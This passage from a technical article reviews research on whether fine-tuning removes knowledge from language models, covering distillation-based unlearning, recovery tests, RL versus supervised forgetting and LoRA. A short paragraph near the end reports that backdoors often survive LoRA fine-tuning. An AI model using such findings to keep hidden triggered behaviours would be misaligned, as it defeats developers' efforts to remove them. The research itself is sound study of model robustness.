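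Training a new network comes closer to removal. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suppressed a capability in one model, then trained a randomly initialised student to imitate that model's outputs. The student starts with none of the old knowledge, so it can learn only what the outputs reveal. The paper reports that this makes unlearning more robust. Its standard for comparison is a model trained on data that excluded the unwanted material.

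This distillation takes a lot of compute, because the student trained for as many steps as the original model did in pretraining. It also does not guarantee complete removal, because the student learned from the suppressed model's predictions on the original pretraining data, and those predictions could still contain traces of the unwanted knowledge.

### If retraining can restore anything, does recovery prove anything?

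When recovery tests retrain a model on the same facts they later check, the model's success is weak evidence that it had kept those facts, because enough retraining can teach a model almost anything. Deeb and Roger add that a number of retraining steps means little without a baseline, since nobody knows in advance how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge.

One answer is to test the model on facts absent from the retraining data, as Deeb and Roger and Zheng and colleagues did. The other is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the material. The two can be combined:

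share retained = (a_tuned − a_never) / (a_original − a_never)

Each a is a model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the same retraining. The three models are the fine-tuned model, a model that never learned the facts, and the original. If their accuracies are 62%, 27% and 70%, the fine-tuned model has kept 81% of the knowledge. Subtracting the second accuracy from the other two removes the effects of guessing and of anything the retraining data taught about the held-out facts.

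Held-out examples are less useful for testing whether a model has kept a rule. If a model loses Othello's flipping rule and we retrain it on half of the possible positions, it can learn the rule from those and apply it to the others. Instead, we have to compare how much training the model needs to relearn the rule with how much a model that never learned it needs, as Marosi and Antal did in chess.

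A failed recovery is harder to interpret, because the retraining may have been poorly chosen and some fine-tuning methods are designed to make a model slow to relearn. Evidence of removal is strongest when several different recovery attempts do no better on the fine-tuned model than on a model that never learned the material.

### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of released models before and after different stages of training. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%. This seems like a simple reason why reinforcement learning would preserve more of what a model had learned.

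However, much of the difference comes from rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in this format. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before the stored value changes, which takes about 80 updates of 0.000001 in the same direction.

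Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning in a 32-bit format, which rounds less. The models performed identically, but the weights that had previously stayed unchanged now changed too. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only exaggerates a real tendency of reinforcement learning to avoid certain weights. Even so, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes more of the weights as training continues. In any case, the number of changed weights is a poor guide to what survives, since changing just two numbers silenced a feature in case A of the toy network.

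### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general capabilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

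They explain this by how far training moves the model's output probabilities. Suppose a question has two right answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, with the other 0.5 spread over wrong answers. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and strengthens the right ones. In their analysis, it tends towards the nearest correct solution, which here is 0.8 and 0.2. Supervised examples that always give the second answer push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The distance from the base model is

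KL(π‖π_base) = Σ π · ln(π/π_base),

which is ln 2, or 0.69, for the first solution and ln 10, or 2.30, for the second.

In a small image experiment, a closely related distance, KL(π_base‖π), accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the same distance accounted for 71%. Supervised training on the nearest correct answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from which answers the model learns rather than from the reward itself.

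Joshi and colleagues dispute that training on a model's own outputs prevents forgetting. In one test, supervised fine-tuning with better settings matched reinforcement learning's score on the new task and preserved essentially all of the model's old abilities. In another, a model learned science and then tool use without forgetting the science, after the researchers changed only the learning rate and batch size in the second stage. They also found that training on a model's own outputs can cause severe forgetting if developers choose the settings by new-task performance alone. Such training may work better than supervised fine-tuning when the settings are poor, but it isn't necessary for keeping old abilities.

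Low learning rates don't always help either. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for one pass through a dataset at each of two learning rates. The model's instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower one. The run at the lower rate had also learned less of the new task. It may have ended during a temporary collapse like the one Palit and colleagues describe, though *Rethinking Generalization* doesn't test this.

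These comparisons use benchmark scores, which can't separate lost features from unused ones. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, searched a model for the circuit of attention heads that help it answer science questions. They report that about 68% of the heads in the base model's circuit remained there after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

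Those figures should be compared with chance, because the circuits contained about half of the model's heads. Random sets of the same sizes would include about 51% and 46% of the heads in the base model's circuit. The reinforcement-learning circuit's overlap is well above chance, but the supervised circuit's is only slightly above it. We also can't tell how much of the turnover reflects damage without knowing how much the circuit changes when the search is run twice on the same model.

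Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, although it moved the output probabilities further from the base model's. They measured this distance on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one, so the two findings are not directly comparable, even though they seem to contradict each other.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

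W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices and only they are trained. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. Anyone who keeps W can subtract BA and get the base model back exactly. The combined model W′ can still forget, however.

Early evidence favoured LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on programming instructions scored 0.509 on general abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. When the models were fine-tuned on mathematics instead, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 and 0.559. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA's average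 accuracy at the end was five points lower than full fine-tuning's.

The learning rate again explains some of the disagreement. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, point out that Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning only at the rates that were best for learning the new task. When Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates, they found that for every LoRA model there was a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and learned at least as much, provided it was trained with the same algorithm as in pretraining. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less even at equal performance on the new task, but forgot more at high learning rates.

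LoRA tends to leave old associations in place, which is a disadvantage when developers want to remove them. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Backdoors often still worked after later training with LoRA, while full fine-tuning overwrote more of them.

### The conditions for real loss

| Condition | Direction of the evidence | Main reservation |
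|---|---|---|
| Longer fine-tuning | More real loss; in Luo and colleagues' grammar models, features decayed long after the behaviour had gone | Most relearning tests used small models |
| Higher learning rate | Usually more loss for the same progress on the new task | Some of the loss reverses, and short runs at low rates can look worse |
| Weight decay | Speeds the loss of features that the new data don't use | Shown mainly in small grammar models |
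| Reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning | Usually less forgetting | Better settings for supervised training can close much of the gap |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Mixed; often less forgetting, but also less learning | The result depends on the learning rate |
| New task still needs the old feature | The feature tends to survive | Its readout may still change |
| New facts share answers with the old ones | Slow, lasting loss of individual facts | Tested mainly with invented facts |
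| New answers differ from the old ones | A sudden drop that is mostly reversible | Slow, lasting loss can follow |
| Little spare capacity | New learning overwrites old knowledge | Measured by performance, not by probes |
| Replaying old or self-generated text | Much less forgetting | Can't create room in a full model |
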